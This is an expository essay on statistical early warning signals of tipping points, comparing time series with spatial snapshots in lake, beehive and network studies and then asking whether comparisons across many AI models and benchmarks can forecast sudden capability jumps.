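In a lake experiment, a nearby untreated lake is the counterpart of a population on constant food. Carpenter (2011) describes a food-web experiment, lasting several years, in which researchers added bass, a predatory fish, to one lake and left a reference lake alone. Carpenter notes that a time series can give a warning well in advance if the transition is slow and researchers sample the right variables often.

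Cline, Seekell and colleagues (2012), in *Spatial early warning signals discerned from prey fish behavior*, analysed spatial data from such an experiment. They caught small prey fish at many points in the lake as predators were added, and the catch eventually fell by more than 80%. Spatial variance, skewness and autocorrelation all signalled the transition more than a year ahead, and a shift of the spatial variation towards low frequencies was the most powerful indicator.

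Cline and colleagues attributed the warning signals to both the falling biomass and a change in where the fish lived. They expected predators to drive the fish from open water to refuges near the shore.

Suppose ten sampling points yield 10 fish each. Most of the fish then move inshore, so two points yield 40 each and the other eight average 2.5. The total catch is still 100, so a record of the total shows no change. But the variance across the points has risen from 0 to 250, and the distribution has become strongly skewed. The broad contrast between the shore and open water also adds to the low-frequency part of the spectrum.

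None of these changes requires slower recovery, so the theory of critical slowing down does not explain them. They are still a useful warning because the fish respond to the predators before the predators have eaten most of them. The example would not apply to organisms that cannot move away from danger.

The choice of statistic also matters once the decline starts. If four fifths of the fish in the example disappear and the rest are distributed in the same proportions as before, the variance drops from 250 to 10, while the CV stays at 1.58. Someone who first surveyed the lake late in the decline could mistake the low variance for a sign of health.

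### Maps of algae against records from rafts

A lake can shift from clear water to a dense growth of algae, called an algal bloom, when nutrients wash in. Some blooms consist of cyanobacteria (blue-green algae), which can be toxic.

Butitta and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, added nutrients to a lake until cyanobacteria bloomed, and mapped the cyanobacteria at fine resolution with a mobile sensor platform. Spatial variance, spatial autocorrelation and an index of extreme values rose before the bloom but did not change in the reference lake. This is the clearest success for spatial statistics in a lake, since the signal appeared only where the researchers had caused a shift.

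A later experiment by Buelo, Pace and colleagues (2022), reported in *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics*, gave a different result. They again fertilised one lake and monitored an adjacent one. They collected frequent readings over time, which Buelo said in a talk came from stationary rafts, and high-resolution spatial data. They computed the standard deviation and autocorrelation for both the temporal and the spatial data.

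The standard deviation over time, computed in a rolling window, rose before the bloom in most variables. Temporal autocorrelation, spatial standard deviation and Moran's I gave little or no warning. In this comparison, time series gave earlier and more reliable warning than spatial data, but only through the standard deviation.

Buelo and colleagues also used the temporal statistics to trigger alarms, with a method called quickest detection. It adds up the evidence for a change as each reading arrives and triggers an alarm when the total passes a threshold. They applied it to this and earlier experiments, some with added nutrients and some without. The standard deviation triggered alarms 2.5 to 8.3 times as often when a lake was being pushed towards a bloom as when it was not. Autocorrelation did not produce more true alarms than false ones for any variable.

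How useful those ratios are depends on how common blooms are. If a lake has a 10% chance of being on its way to a bloom, a single alarm with a ratio of 2.5 raises that chance to 22%, and one with a ratio of 8.3 raises it to 48%. Even at the top of the range, about half of the alarms in such lakes would be false.

For the spatial test, the team's analysis code, *TvS AlgalBloom EWS*, subtracts the reference lake's statistic from the fertilised lake's on each date, which removes the effect of any weather the two lakes share. It then tests for a trend in this difference from the start of fertilisation to the start of the bloom. The mapped variables were a cyanobacterial pigment, dissolved oxygen and pH.

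This kind of test depends on the number of surveys, because each map yields one value of Moran's I, even if it contains thousands of readings. In the rank test that the code uses, even a perfectly steady rise has a p-value of 0.08 with four maps in the window and 0.02 with five. Weekly surveys in the month before a bloom therefore cannot produce a significant trend, while a raft taking frequent readings collects plenty of data over the same month. Too few maps could explain why a real rise went undetected, but not why Butitta and colleagues detected one.

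The code's results also show that, in the window before the bloom, the skewness of oxygen and pH across the lake was lower in the fertilised lake than in the reference lake, and the kurtosis was higher. The lower skewness could still be a warning. Bandara and colleagues point out that skewness can rise or fall before a tipping point depending on the direction in which the system is moving, and they adjust its sign accordingly. However, these results are average differences between two lakes that may have differed in the same way before anyone added nutrients.

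Oxygen and pH are also indirect measures of algae. In *Evaluation of temporal and spatial indicators of regime shifts in shallow lakes*, a thesis on lakes that had not been experimentally fertilised, the spatial standard deviation of both variables failed to indicate a second bloom. The thesis attributes this to other contributors to the lake's production besides algae. Algae can also drift with the wind, so patches on a map may be due to a breeze on the day of the survey.

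Time series have also given warnings early enough to act on. In an experiment reported in the University of Virginia's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*, researchers stopped adding nutrients to a lake once its readings had passed pre-set limits. Algal growth soon fell to levels similar to an unfertilised lake's. A lake that kept receiving nutrients developed a large bloom more than two weeks after the warnings. Stopping the nutrients worked partly because the researchers controlled the supply, which the owner of a lake surrounded by farmland does not.

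*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* describes six whole-lake nutrient additions that led to five blooms. In all but one case, at least one temporal indicator gave a signal before algal pigment peaked. A signal from any one indicator counts, which weakens the test. If five independent indicators each have a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41%. A signal before the peak may also come too late to prevent the bloom, because the bloom starts before pigment peaks.

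### Long records that gave little warning

The lake experiments had an advantage over ordinary monitoring because the researchers knew what the stress was and when it began. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the methods on long monitoring records from nine lakes around the world, including Lake Washington, Lake Kinneret and Windermere, in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

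They first asked which lakes had passed through a critical transition, meaning a fold. They required an abrupt change in the record over time, a matching break when they plotted plankton against environmental conditions, and two separate clusters of plankton densities. They tested the phytoplankton (drifting algae) and the zooplankton (the small animals that eat them) in each lake. Only four of the 18 records met all three criteria, and no lake had a critical transition in both groups. Many of the other records contained sudden changes, but critical slowing down need not precede changes of those kinds.

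They then tested 44 records that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. Before the comparison, they tried combinations of four ways to remove trends and four ways to remove seasonal patterns, and chose those that gave the most correct predictions in the transitioning lakes. Even with this advantage, most indicators did no better than chance, and a machine-learning classifier trained to recognise tipping points also did poorly.

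The records up to the transition were short, covering 9 to 30 years with a median of 17. A standard deviation estimated from 17 independent yearly values is typically off by about 18%, and one estimated from a rolling window half that length is off by about 27%. Errors of that size make a moderate rise in variance hard to detect. Monthly values provide more data, but the analyst then has to remove the seasonal cycle.

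Indicators that combined several species did slightly better than those based on one, which is mild evidence for measuring more units at once. But species differ in how fast they grow and what they eat, so variation across species is not a substitute for a record of one species over time.

The hive study of November 2026, in which Proverbio and colleagues found no actionable warning, had much denser data, with sensors recording the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. In northern Italy in 2018, five colonies heavily infested with a parasitic mite eventually collapsed, while five treated colonies survived. The team measured how steadily each indicator changed over time and how well that trend separated the two groups.

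The AUC score is the probability that a randomly chosen collapsing case ranks above a randomly chosen surviving one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the two groups are perfectly separated.

| Trend in hive temperature | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With five hives in each group and one value per hive, a useless indicator would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. All the scores in the table are within one standard deviation of 0.5, so the data do not show that the mean is better than the other indicators, or that the variance is worse than chance.

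Proverbio and colleagues also calculated when an alert based on the mean would have gone off. In the 20-minute data, it went off in all ten hives, including the five that survived. The median date was 20 September for the infested hives and 23 September for the healthy ones. In the daily averages, it went off in all five healthy hives but in only three of the five that collapsed. The team chose the alert threshold using the same hives, so the alert would probably do worse on new ones.

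Part of the problem was the choice to measure temperature. Bees keep their nest near 35 °C in summer, so in several hives the temperature stayed steady while the colony shrank. In autumn, temperatures dropped in both sick and healthy hives, with the clearest change usually in mid-October. Slow drifts also dominated the fluctuations from the start, so autocorrelation had little room to rise.

Comparing hives on the same day could remove the autumn drop, because all ten stood in similar conditions. Subtracting the healthy hives' average from each infested hive's value would serve the same purpose as the reference lake did for the algae. It would not correct for the bees' control of their own temperature. That would require measuring colony strength directly, which currently means inspecting every comb by hand.

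### When spatial data did better

Spatial data were most useful where the organisms rearranged themselves before their numbers fell. The total number of fish in a lake can stay constant while they crowd towards the shore, which only a survey of many places can reveal. In the algal experiments, the rafts could detect the change from a fixed point because the algae grew there too.

The speed of the shift also mattered. The food web took years to change, which is long enough for dozens of surveys. A bloom can develop within weeks, so continuous sensors are more useful there, because a team that maps the lake once a week has only a handful of maps before the bloom begins. Maps are more useful when the shift approaches slowly and nobody has kept a record, since a team can survey many places in one day but cannot collect measurements from past years.

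Mixing can weaken spatial warning signals in lakes, as it did in the yeast. In the simulations of *Catastrophic Phase Transitions and Early Warnings in a Spatial Ecological Model* (2009), spatial signals appeared earlier than the signal from variance over time, but stronger diffusion lowered the peak in spatial variance and raised the correlation between places. A small lake that the wind stirs every afternoon may therefore show little spatial variance even as a bloom approaches. Chambers joined by 2 mm holes mix much less, which makes spatial variance easier to detect.

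Measuring the collapsing organism itself helps but does not guarantee a signal. The successful maps showed cyanobacteria, and the thesis on shallow lakes attributed its failure to the use of oxygen and pH. But Buelo and colleagues also mapped a cyanobacterial pigment and got little or no warning from it.

The successful spatial signals in the lakes all came from surveys repeated over time. A single survey, even compared with a map of a healthy lake made on the same day, would not show whether a dense patch of algae was a warning or had formed in a shallow bay where algae always collect.

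## One snapshot of a network against a long record of one node

In the lake experiments, maps gave the better warning in some cases and time series in others, and some of the failures may be due to having too few maps. A simulation avoids that problem because the modeller can record every place at every moment and compute both spatial and temporal statistics for the same collapse.

### A lead of 110 steps

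In *Catastrophic Phase Transitions and Early Warnings in a Spatial Ecological Model* (2009), Fernández and Fort simulated harvested biomass on a square grid. Each cell followed the same harvest equation as van de Leemput's landscapes, and biomass diffused between neighbouring cells. The ceiling on biomass varied randomly between cells, from 5 to 10 with an average of 7.5. They raised the harvest rate c from 1 to 3 in 1,000 small steps. At each step they computed the spatial variance from all the cells, and the temporal variance from the grid's average biomass over the latest 50 to 150 steps.

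The spatial variance peaked at c = 2.08, about 110 steps before the temporal variance peaked at c = 2.30. The temporal variance lags because its window still includes readings from when little was changing, while a snapshot uses only current readings. The spatial variance still peaked first when Fernández and Fort added random noise to the harvest rate, and it showed a clear peak even with only nine sampled cells.

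However, average biomass had fallen by almost half by the time of that peak. Under the harvest equation without diffusion, a cell with a ceiling of 6 collapses at c = 1.69, one with a ceiling of 7.5 at 2.02, and one with a ceiling of 10 at 2.60. Because the cells collapse one after another, the variance is largest when about half of them have collapsed. Two equal groups of cells 4.15 units of biomass apart would have a variance of 4.3, as in the simulation. The basic model had no random noise, so growing random fluctuations cannot have caused the rise.

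Fernández and Fort froze the harvest rate at the peak in variance to test whether it gave enough warning to prevent collapse. With weak diffusion, the decline stopped and the grid kept a mixture of full and collapsed cells. With diffusion five times stronger, the whole grid collapsed, and freezing the rate saved it only when they did so earlier, at c = 1.9. A manager would have to act on the rise in variance, before the peak.

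### Statistics that rise on one network and fall on another

The cells in this grid differed in quality, but each had four neighbours. In most real networks, the nodes, or units, also differ in how many links they have. MacLaren and colleagues tested six spatial statistics on 35 such networks, including food webs, friendship networks and the London Underground. They simulated four kinds of dynamics: a general "double-well" model in which each node has a low and a high state, species that benefit one another, an epidemic, and gene regulation. They pushed the nodes towards a tipping point either with a stress applied equally to all of them or by changing the coupling, the strength of the links. This gave ten scenarios.

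No statistic succeeded in all 350 combinations of network and scenario. The spatial CV succeeded in 76% of them, skewness in 69%, variance in 54%, Moran's I in 48% and kurtosis in 42%. These figures are somewhat generous, because a statistic could count as a success if it fell for most of the approach and then rose over the last five readings.

In one example, MacLaren and colleagues studied a network of 75 drugs, linked where medical records show an interaction. They measured each statistic's trend with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if the statistic rises at every step towards the tipping point and −1 if it falls at every step. When they strengthened the coupling until nodes jumped from the low state to the high one, τ was 1 for the CV and −0.48 for Moran's I. When they weakened the coupling until nodes dropped from the high state, τ was −0.87 for the CV and 0.84 for Moran's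 I. An observer who chose the CV because it rose in the first case would have chosen wrongly in the second, where Moran's I rose instead.

Whether the coefficient of variation (CV) across nodes rises or falls depends on the type of stress, because nodes differ in how many links they have. A node receives input from all its neighbours, so well-connected nodes receive more. As a uniform stress rises, the nodes nearest their thresholds pull away from the rest and the CV increases. Weakening the coupling reduces input most for the well-connected nodes, so the nodes' states converge and the CV falls.

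Most earlier theory concerned regular grids, and its results did not carry over. On a 100-node grid where every node had four neighbours, skewness succeeded in only two of the ten scenarios. Most of the statistics were also noisier there than on the irregular networks. This hints that the statistics reflected differences between the nodes' normal states, which a regular grid lacks.

### The two parts of spatial variance

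Masuda made this precise in August 2026. Each reading in a snapshot is the sum of a node's steady value, the level it would hold without noise, and a random fluctuation that averages zero. Computing the spatial variance means squaring deviations, which produces cross products of steady values and fluctuations. These average zero because the fluctuations do, so two terms remain:

expected spatial variance = variance of the steady values + fluctuation term

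fluctuation term = (sum of the nodes' own variances − N × variance of their mean) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of nodes. The split is exact at any distance from a tipping point. The subtraction in the second formula removes any movement that all nodes share. The table applies the formulas to three made-up nodes.

| | Steady values | Variance of steady values | Variance of each node over time | Fluctuation term | Expected spatial variance |
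|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the tipping point, independent fluctuations | 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| Nearer, independent fluctuations | 4.5, 5, 5.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Nearer, all nodes fluctuating together | 4.5, 5, 5.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |

From the first row to the second, the variance of every node's fluctuations quadruples, which a long record of any one node would show. But the spatial variance falls by 41% because the steady values have converged, as they do when coupling weakens. In the last row, the nodes fluctuate just as much but in step, so a snapshot shows no fluctuation.

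The steady values can move closer together or further apart, depending on the network and the stressor, so their variance can hide a warning signal or produce a false one. That variance stays finite up to the tipping point, so any unbounded growth must come from the fluctuation term.

### What grows near a fold

Near a fold, one pattern of movement recovers far more slowly than all the others and dominates the fluctuations. Suppose this pattern moves three nodes in the proportions 1:2:3. Each snapshot then shows the steady values plus g, 2g and 3g, where g is a random number that differs between snapshots. The pattern contributes g² to the spread across the nodes. The average of g² is inversely proportional to the recovery rate, so this average grows in proportion to the recovery time and about quadruples when the distance to the fold shrinks to a sixteenth.

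This growth occurs only if noise excites the slow pattern and the pattern moves some nodes more than others. A pattern that moves all nodes equally adds no spread, however large g becomes. The slow pattern does this when identical nodes each have the same number of equally strong links, as in the ring of ten patches.

The CV behaves differently because it divides by the mean, which also moves with g. The pattern g, 2g, 3g has a standard deviation of g and a mean of 2g (ignoring signs), a ratio of 0.5 at any size. If all three steady values are 10, the CV is 0.08 when g is 1 and 0.25 when g is 5, and it levels off towards 0.5 as g grows. It can still give a useful warning while the mean has barely moved. Masuda also points out that real fluctuations may knock a system out of its state before these limits apply.

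Moran's I depends on the shape of the movement across the nodes, not its size. For three nodes in a row with unrelated fluctuations and equal steady values, it averages −0.5. As the fold approaches, it rises to 0 if the slow pattern along the row is 1:2:3 but falls to −1 if the pattern is 1:2:1, so neither a rise nor a fall is a general warning sign. Skewness has the further problem that its sign depends on the sign of g, so close to the fold it flips at random between snapshots.

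A single snapshot also gives a poor estimate of the spatial variance close to a fold, even if it covers thousands of nodes. All the nodes share the same random g, so adding nodes does not average it out. Masuda showed that the standard deviation of the measured variance approaches √2 times its expected value, whatever the size of the network. If g follows a normal distribution, about a quarter of snapshots would show less than a tenth of the expected variance. Fifty separate yeast cultures avoid this problem because random disturbances affect each one independently. On a network, a reliable estimate would need several snapshots spaced further apart than the recovery time, which is long near a fold.

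### Subtracting each node's own baseline

The baseline method of Bandara and colleagues, which subtracts the mean of each node's first five readings before taking the variance, removes the differences in steady values that existed at the start. In Masuda's terms, the expected result is

variance of the nodes' shifts + fluctuation term now + (fluctuation term at baseline) / 5

A shift is the change in a node's steady value since the baseline. For the three made-up nodes, the shifts between the first two rows of the table are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, with a variance of 0.25. The new statistic therefore rises from 0.12 to 0.67, while the ordinary spatial variance falls from 1.10 to 0.65.

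They tested the method in the same four models and ten scenarios as MacLaren and colleagues, on 40 networks of 29 to 6,927 nodes. In each run, they changed the stress or the coupling in up to 100 small steps and took one snapshot at each. Averaged across networks, the baseline-referenced variance rose towards the tipping point in all ten scenarios. They also tested whether the rise became steeper, as theory predicts near a tipping point. It became steeper in at least 85% of networks in eight of the scenarios, and in 60% in the worst scenario. When coupling weakened, the rise in ordinary variance became steeper in at most 20% of networks.

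They then compared one snapshot of the network per step with a long record of one node. For ten randomly chosen nodes in each network, they collected 200 roughly independent readings at each step and computed the variance over time. Even with all 200 readings, a single node scored lower than the baseline-referenced snapshot in every scenario on all three measures: Kendall's τ, the steepening test, and a version of that test that could raise an alarm during the run.

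A snapshot of about 20% of the nodes did almost as well as a full one, and choosing those nodes at random worked about as well as the seven other selection rules tested. The smaller sample makes the sampling error about 2.2 times as large, but a trend over dozens of steps can still be detectable.

### Why the snapshot won

The method needs early readings, so a single snapshot is not strictly enough. Someone who first surveys a system when it is already in trouble will not have these readings. Even when they are available, the user must know that the system was far from its tipping point at the time, which is close to what the method is supposed to reveal.

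A snapshot saves time more than effort. In a network of 100 nodes, one full snapshot takes 100 readings, half as many as the 200-reading record, but in the largest network it takes 6,927 readings. Bandara and colleagues note that combining the records of several nodes usually improves a temporal signal, but they compared the snapshot only with single-node records.

A more basic objection is that the comparison is between two different quantities. The variance of one node's record contains only fluctuations, whereas the baseline-referenced variance also contains the nodes' shifts, which change smoothly and need no averaging. In an illustrative calculation for three nodes in a row, using the double-well model and the study's noise strength of 0.1, the shifts account for about half of the baseline-referenced variance just before the end nodes collapse under rising stress (0.0044, against 0.0046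 from fluctuations).

The other three models, which account for six of the ten scenarios, used a noise strength of 0.001. The fluctuation term is proportional to the square of the noise strength, so in the same calculation it would be 10,000 times smaller, and the shifts would make up almost all of the signal. This fits one of the two hardest scenarios for the method, a growing epidemic, where every node stays near zero infection until the threshold, so there are almost no shifts to detect. It does not explain the other, a rising stress in the double-well model, where the nodes do shift.

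A long record of one node also shows the shift in that node's mean state. Comparing the snapshot with that shift would have been a harder test, and the result might have been much closer.

Shifts can also grow when no tipping point is near. Suppose three nodes respond linearly to stress, with slopes of 1, 2 and 3. After one, two, three and four units of stress, the variance of their shifts is 1, 4, 9 and 16. This rise steepens at every step, so it would probably pass the steepening test even though no collapse is near. Bandara and colleagues set their alarm threshold so that a statistic rising linearly with random noise would rarely trigger it. But every scenario they simulated ended in a tipping point, so they did not test how often the method would raise a false alarm in a system whose nodes merely respond at different rates.

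In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) addressed false alarms in a single unit's record. He noted that strengthening noise alone can give a Kendall's τ close to 1 when no tipping point is near. His method fits the measured variances with a curve that rises to infinity at some future stress level, and raises an alarm only if this curve fits much better than a straight line at three successive steps. In the double-well model, it detected the approaching fold in all 100 runs. In one run, it raised the alarm at a stress of 2.70 and estimated the fold at 3.19, compared with a true value of 3.08, but the estimates varied considerably between runs.

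The long record of one node requires up to 5,000 readings, with 100 at each of up to 50 stress levels. Applying the same fit to snapshots would need caution, because shifts add a part to the spatial variance that need not follow the predicted curve. The method also compares that curve only with a straight line, so a smoothly accelerating rise might produce a false positive too.

Bandara and colleagues left tests on real systems for future work. Seaweed plots or individual trees would fit the method better than repeated maps of a fertilised lake, because they stay in place. Algae drift, so the baseline for one spot in the lake may describe a patch of water that has since moved.

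### Collapses that the chosen variable does not show

The finding that any fifth of the nodes is enough may depend on the kind of system. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (*Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, 2013) modelled a predator that eats only the adults of its prey. They raised the predator's death rate in small steps until its population collapsed at a fold, and at each step computed the CV and the autocorrelation from a record of 50,000 time units, far longer than any ecologist could collect.

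Neither the predator nor the adult prey showed warning signals before the predator collapsed. The juvenile prey did, but only when random variation affected juveniles separately from the other two groups. When the variation affected only adults, or all three groups identically, none of the populations showed warning signals, and the autocorrelations fell as the collapse approached.

Recovery still slowed, but almost entirely in the number of juveniles. The other directions of change, which involve the adults and predators, became more stable near the fold, so noise that pushed the system only in those directions died away faster than before. Boerlijst and colleagues pointed out that the same reasoning applies to spatial correlation, and that surveys of exploited fish stocks often count only older fish. They found a similar lack of warning among the prey in a more detailed model that tracked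 prey body size.

Masuda's analysis suggests why this problem did not appear in the network simulations. In a cooperative system, an increase in one node never holds back another. The slow pattern therefore moves every node in the same direction, and independent noise at every node always triggers it. All four network models are cooperative under the conditions Masuda considers. A predator-prey system is not cooperative, because more predators mean fewer adult prey. Bandara and colleagues included several food webs among their networks, but simulated only cooperative dynamics on them.

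When the slow pattern is confined to a few nodes, a full snapshot has an advantage over a record of one node because it at least includes those nodes. A snapshot of only a sample of nodes loses part of this advantage. If only one node in a network of 100 slowed down, a random sample of 20 would miss it four times out of five.

A partly misdirected measurement does not hide the signal for good, but it can delay it until the warning has little use. In *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, Susanne and Peter Ditlevsen (2026) consider an observer who measures a mixture of the slowing variable, X, and an unrelated stable one, Y. If θ is the angle between the measured direction and the slowing one, then

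variance of the measurement = cos²θ × variance of X + sin²θ × variance of Y

The signal disappears completely only at a right angle. Suppose θ is 60°, X starts with a variance of 1 and Y has a constant variance of 10. The variance of X would have risen by half when 44% of the distance to the fold remained. The variance of the mixture would not rise by half until only 0.4% remained. Anyone who mistook the mixture for X would therefore think the system was much further from collapse than it was, and a flat record would not be evidence of safety.

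## Many AI models and tasks compared at one date

Long records are even harder to get for an AI model than for a lake. Training adjusts a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, until the developer releases it. The weights then stay fixed, so testing a released model every month gives about the same score each time. The copies that developers save during training, called checkpoints, do show change, but most developers keep them private. A series of one developer's successive models may have only three or four points, and each model will have been trained differently.

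Scores across models are more plentiful. Public leaderboards list results for thousands of models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. These scores predict gradual improvement fairly well, but there is little reason to expect their spread to be an early sign of a sudden change.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) makes the best case for using many models in place of a record over time. A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to build it, such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Researchers usually fit one by training the same design at several sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead used 77 existing public models from 21 families (a family is one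 design at several sizes) and trained none themselves.

They began with each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar skills. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so principal component analysis can compress the eight scores into fewer numbers. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models, then a second that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first sum, roughly an average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%.

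Each model then had three capability numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃. Within a family, S₁ rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, but some families got much more capability from the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues therefore used capability to compare families. For each new task they fitted

log-odds of a correct answer = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, so accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. The researchers estimated the four constants from models that had already taken the test, and could then predict any other model's accuracy from its eight standard scores.

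For readability, the curves express capability as the training compute that a model from Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match it. If C is that compute in units of 10²¹ operations, the fitted log-odds are 2.00 × log₁₀C − 6.11 for unscrambling words and 5.50 × log₁₀C − 8.92 for subtracting three-digit numbers.

| Equivalent compute (operations) | Unscrambling words | Three-digit subtraction |
|---|---|---|
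| 10²² | 2% | 3% |
| 10²³ | 11% | 89% |
| 10²⁴ | 47% | 99.9% |

The same equation gives a subtraction accuracy of about 15% at 2 × 10²² operations and 47% at 4 × 10²², but with only one model per row, the skill would seem to emerge suddenly. Comparing many models at one date can fill in this part of the curve, which a single family with three to five sizes would probably miss.

### How well the predictions held up

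Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to the 47 models with the least training compute and tested them on the 30 with more. On tasks that earlier researchers had considered unpredictable, their errors were much smaller than those of predictions from compute alone. They published the equations in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions were reasonable, though somewhat inaccurate for school mathematics when the models had to answer without working through the steps.

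They also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents. This evidence is more limited because they held out only the top tenth of fewer than 30 models.

Twelve carefully chosen models predicted almost as well as all 47, but random sets did much worse, even with 16 models. Public models are much less interchangeable than the nodes in Bandara and colleagues' networks, where a random fifth of the nodes was nearly as good as the whole network.

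Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested the method on 19 reasoning tasks. For each task, Kearns extracted the capabilities from the other 18, fitted the prediction to the weakest 80% of scores and predicted the strongest 20%. The mean squared error averaged 1.47, compared with 3.56 for predictions based on model size.

These errors are on a log-odds scale, where 1.47 is roughly equivalent to predicting 50% for a model that scores 77%. Two tasks produced more than half of the total error. The error on the median task was 0.68, equivalent to predicting 50% for a model that scores 70%. The method clearly predicts scores better than model size does, but it can still be far off on a single task.

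Kearns also found that the main capability largely tracks model size. An alternative model that treats size separately had a lower average error (1.16), but the difference was not statistically significant.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a comparison at one time predicts what comes next. They collected about 7,000 model versions released between 2022 and 2026. For each level of training compute, they estimated a boundary that only 2% of models should exceed. They fitted this boundary to one period and checked it against the next three months.

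On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is limited evidence that the boundary was accurate, because a boundary set far too high would have 100% of models below it and also be within two points. A second measure, which also penalises a boundary for being too far from the scores, remained stable. On hard mathematics problems, the newer models exceeded the old boundary more often than intended, so the relation between compute and ability had changed.

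Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training could shift the boundary for any benchmark. This had already happened on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Between 2019 and 2024, larger models trained in the usual way made little progress on these puzzles. Scores rose only with OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reasoned at length before answering. Someone comparing earlier models by size would have predicted continued failure.

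### Why models are not replicate populations

Separate yeast cultures can substitute for a long record of one culture because they have the same steady density, recovery speed and noise strength. AI models violate these conditions in several ways.

AI models compared at one date differ in design and training data. Phi-2 and Pythia-12B, two models in Ruan and colleagues' collection, used almost the same training compute, 2.3 × 10²² and 2.2 × 10²² operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Phi-2 scored 58% while Pythia-12B scored 26%, about the same as guessing. Much of the spread across models comes from lasting differences like this one. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) lists ignoring differences between model families as a limitation of earlier scaling laws for benchmarks.

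Researchers can rarely subtract a baseline for an AI model, although they can for the nodes of a network, because the model's earlier states are unavailable unless its developer published checkpoints. Its predecessor is a different model, often of a different size and trained on different data.

Released models also have no steady state that noise disturbs, because their weights don't change, so they have nothing to recover from. A model's answers may vary between attempts, but that variation doesn't carry over from one day to the next. A wide spread of scores across models therefore gives no information about recovery speed.

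There is also no agreed control parameter. Researchers can order models by size, training compute, release date or capability, and each choice gives a different result. BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, used about five times as much training compute as Llama 13B but scored 31% on MMLU, against 48% for Llama 13B. Zhang and colleagues found that the best scores rose with compute much more consistently than the scores of models immediately after initial training.

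Finally, the models are not independent. Models in the same family share a design and usually training data, so 77 models from 21 families provide fewer than 77 independent observations. Developers also train models on the output of other models, which can pass on abilities and mistakes. Ruan and colleagues note that the Phi models were trained on generated text, and suggest that they look unusually efficient because the compute used to generate that text isn't counted.

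Different developers can also use the same benchmark material. While solving ARC puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' number code for colours, which its instructions hadn't mentioned. The ARC Prize Foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained many such puzzles.

Shared influences reduce the spread across models. If every model's deviation has variance σ² and any two deviations have correlation ρ, the expected variance across the models is σ²(1 − ρ), so a snapshot shows only half of the variance when ρ is 0.5. If developers begin using more of the same data, the spread can shrink even if each model's score becomes harder to predict. Shared influences also affect Moran's I. If a researcher treats members of a model family as neighbours, they will be alike because of their shared ancestry.

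### One model on many tasks

Testing one model on many tasks removes the differences between models but not those between tasks, so a large spread across tasks may only mean that some are easier than others. Kearns found that model size explained 52% of the variation in scores on one task and 12% on another. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance improves with scale on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others.

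The spread also changes automatically as a model improves. If each task is scored as solved or failed and the model solves a share p of them, the variance across tasks is p(1 − p), the same formula as for grass cover in the Serengeti. The variance increases about fivefold as the share rises from 5% to 50%, whether the improvement is gradual or sudden.

Scores on different tasks were also correlated in Kearns's data, at 0.64 on average, or 0.48 after removing the effect of model size. If every pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.48, 19 tasks would give about as much information about a model's general level as two independent ones.

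One advantage of tasks over models is that they stay the same over time. A researcher can subtract an earlier model's score on each task and look at how unevenly the scores have improved, much as Bandara and colleagues subtract a baseline from each node. This works only while the tasks are new to the models. A developer can have a model generate and solve many similar puzzles and then train on the solutions, so a rise in scores could come from practice on that type of puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, deliberately or by accident.

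Records of the same task are still valuable where they exist. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a neural network trained on the published checkpoints of open models to predict later accuracy from earlier accuracy. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws. Some of this improvement may come from also using each model's error on individual pieces of text.

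### ARC-AGI-3 when nearly every model scored zero

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test of what comparing models can reveal, because scores rose from almost nothing within months. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells, and players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Scores depend on how many moves a player uses relative to a human baseline. People can solve all of the games, but the most capable models available in March 2026 scored below 1%.

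At that point, there was almost no useful data for an observational scaling law. When Ruan and colleagues extended their method to harder benchmarks, they included only those on which at least some open models already performed well enough to be informative.

Small differences between low scores can change a forecast a lot. Suppose one model scores 0.2% and another, one step more capable, scores 0.4%. Extending a straight line through their log-odds puts a score of 50% about eight steps beyond the second model. If the second model had scored 0.8% instead, only 0.4 percentage points higher, the same calculation would give about three and a half steps.

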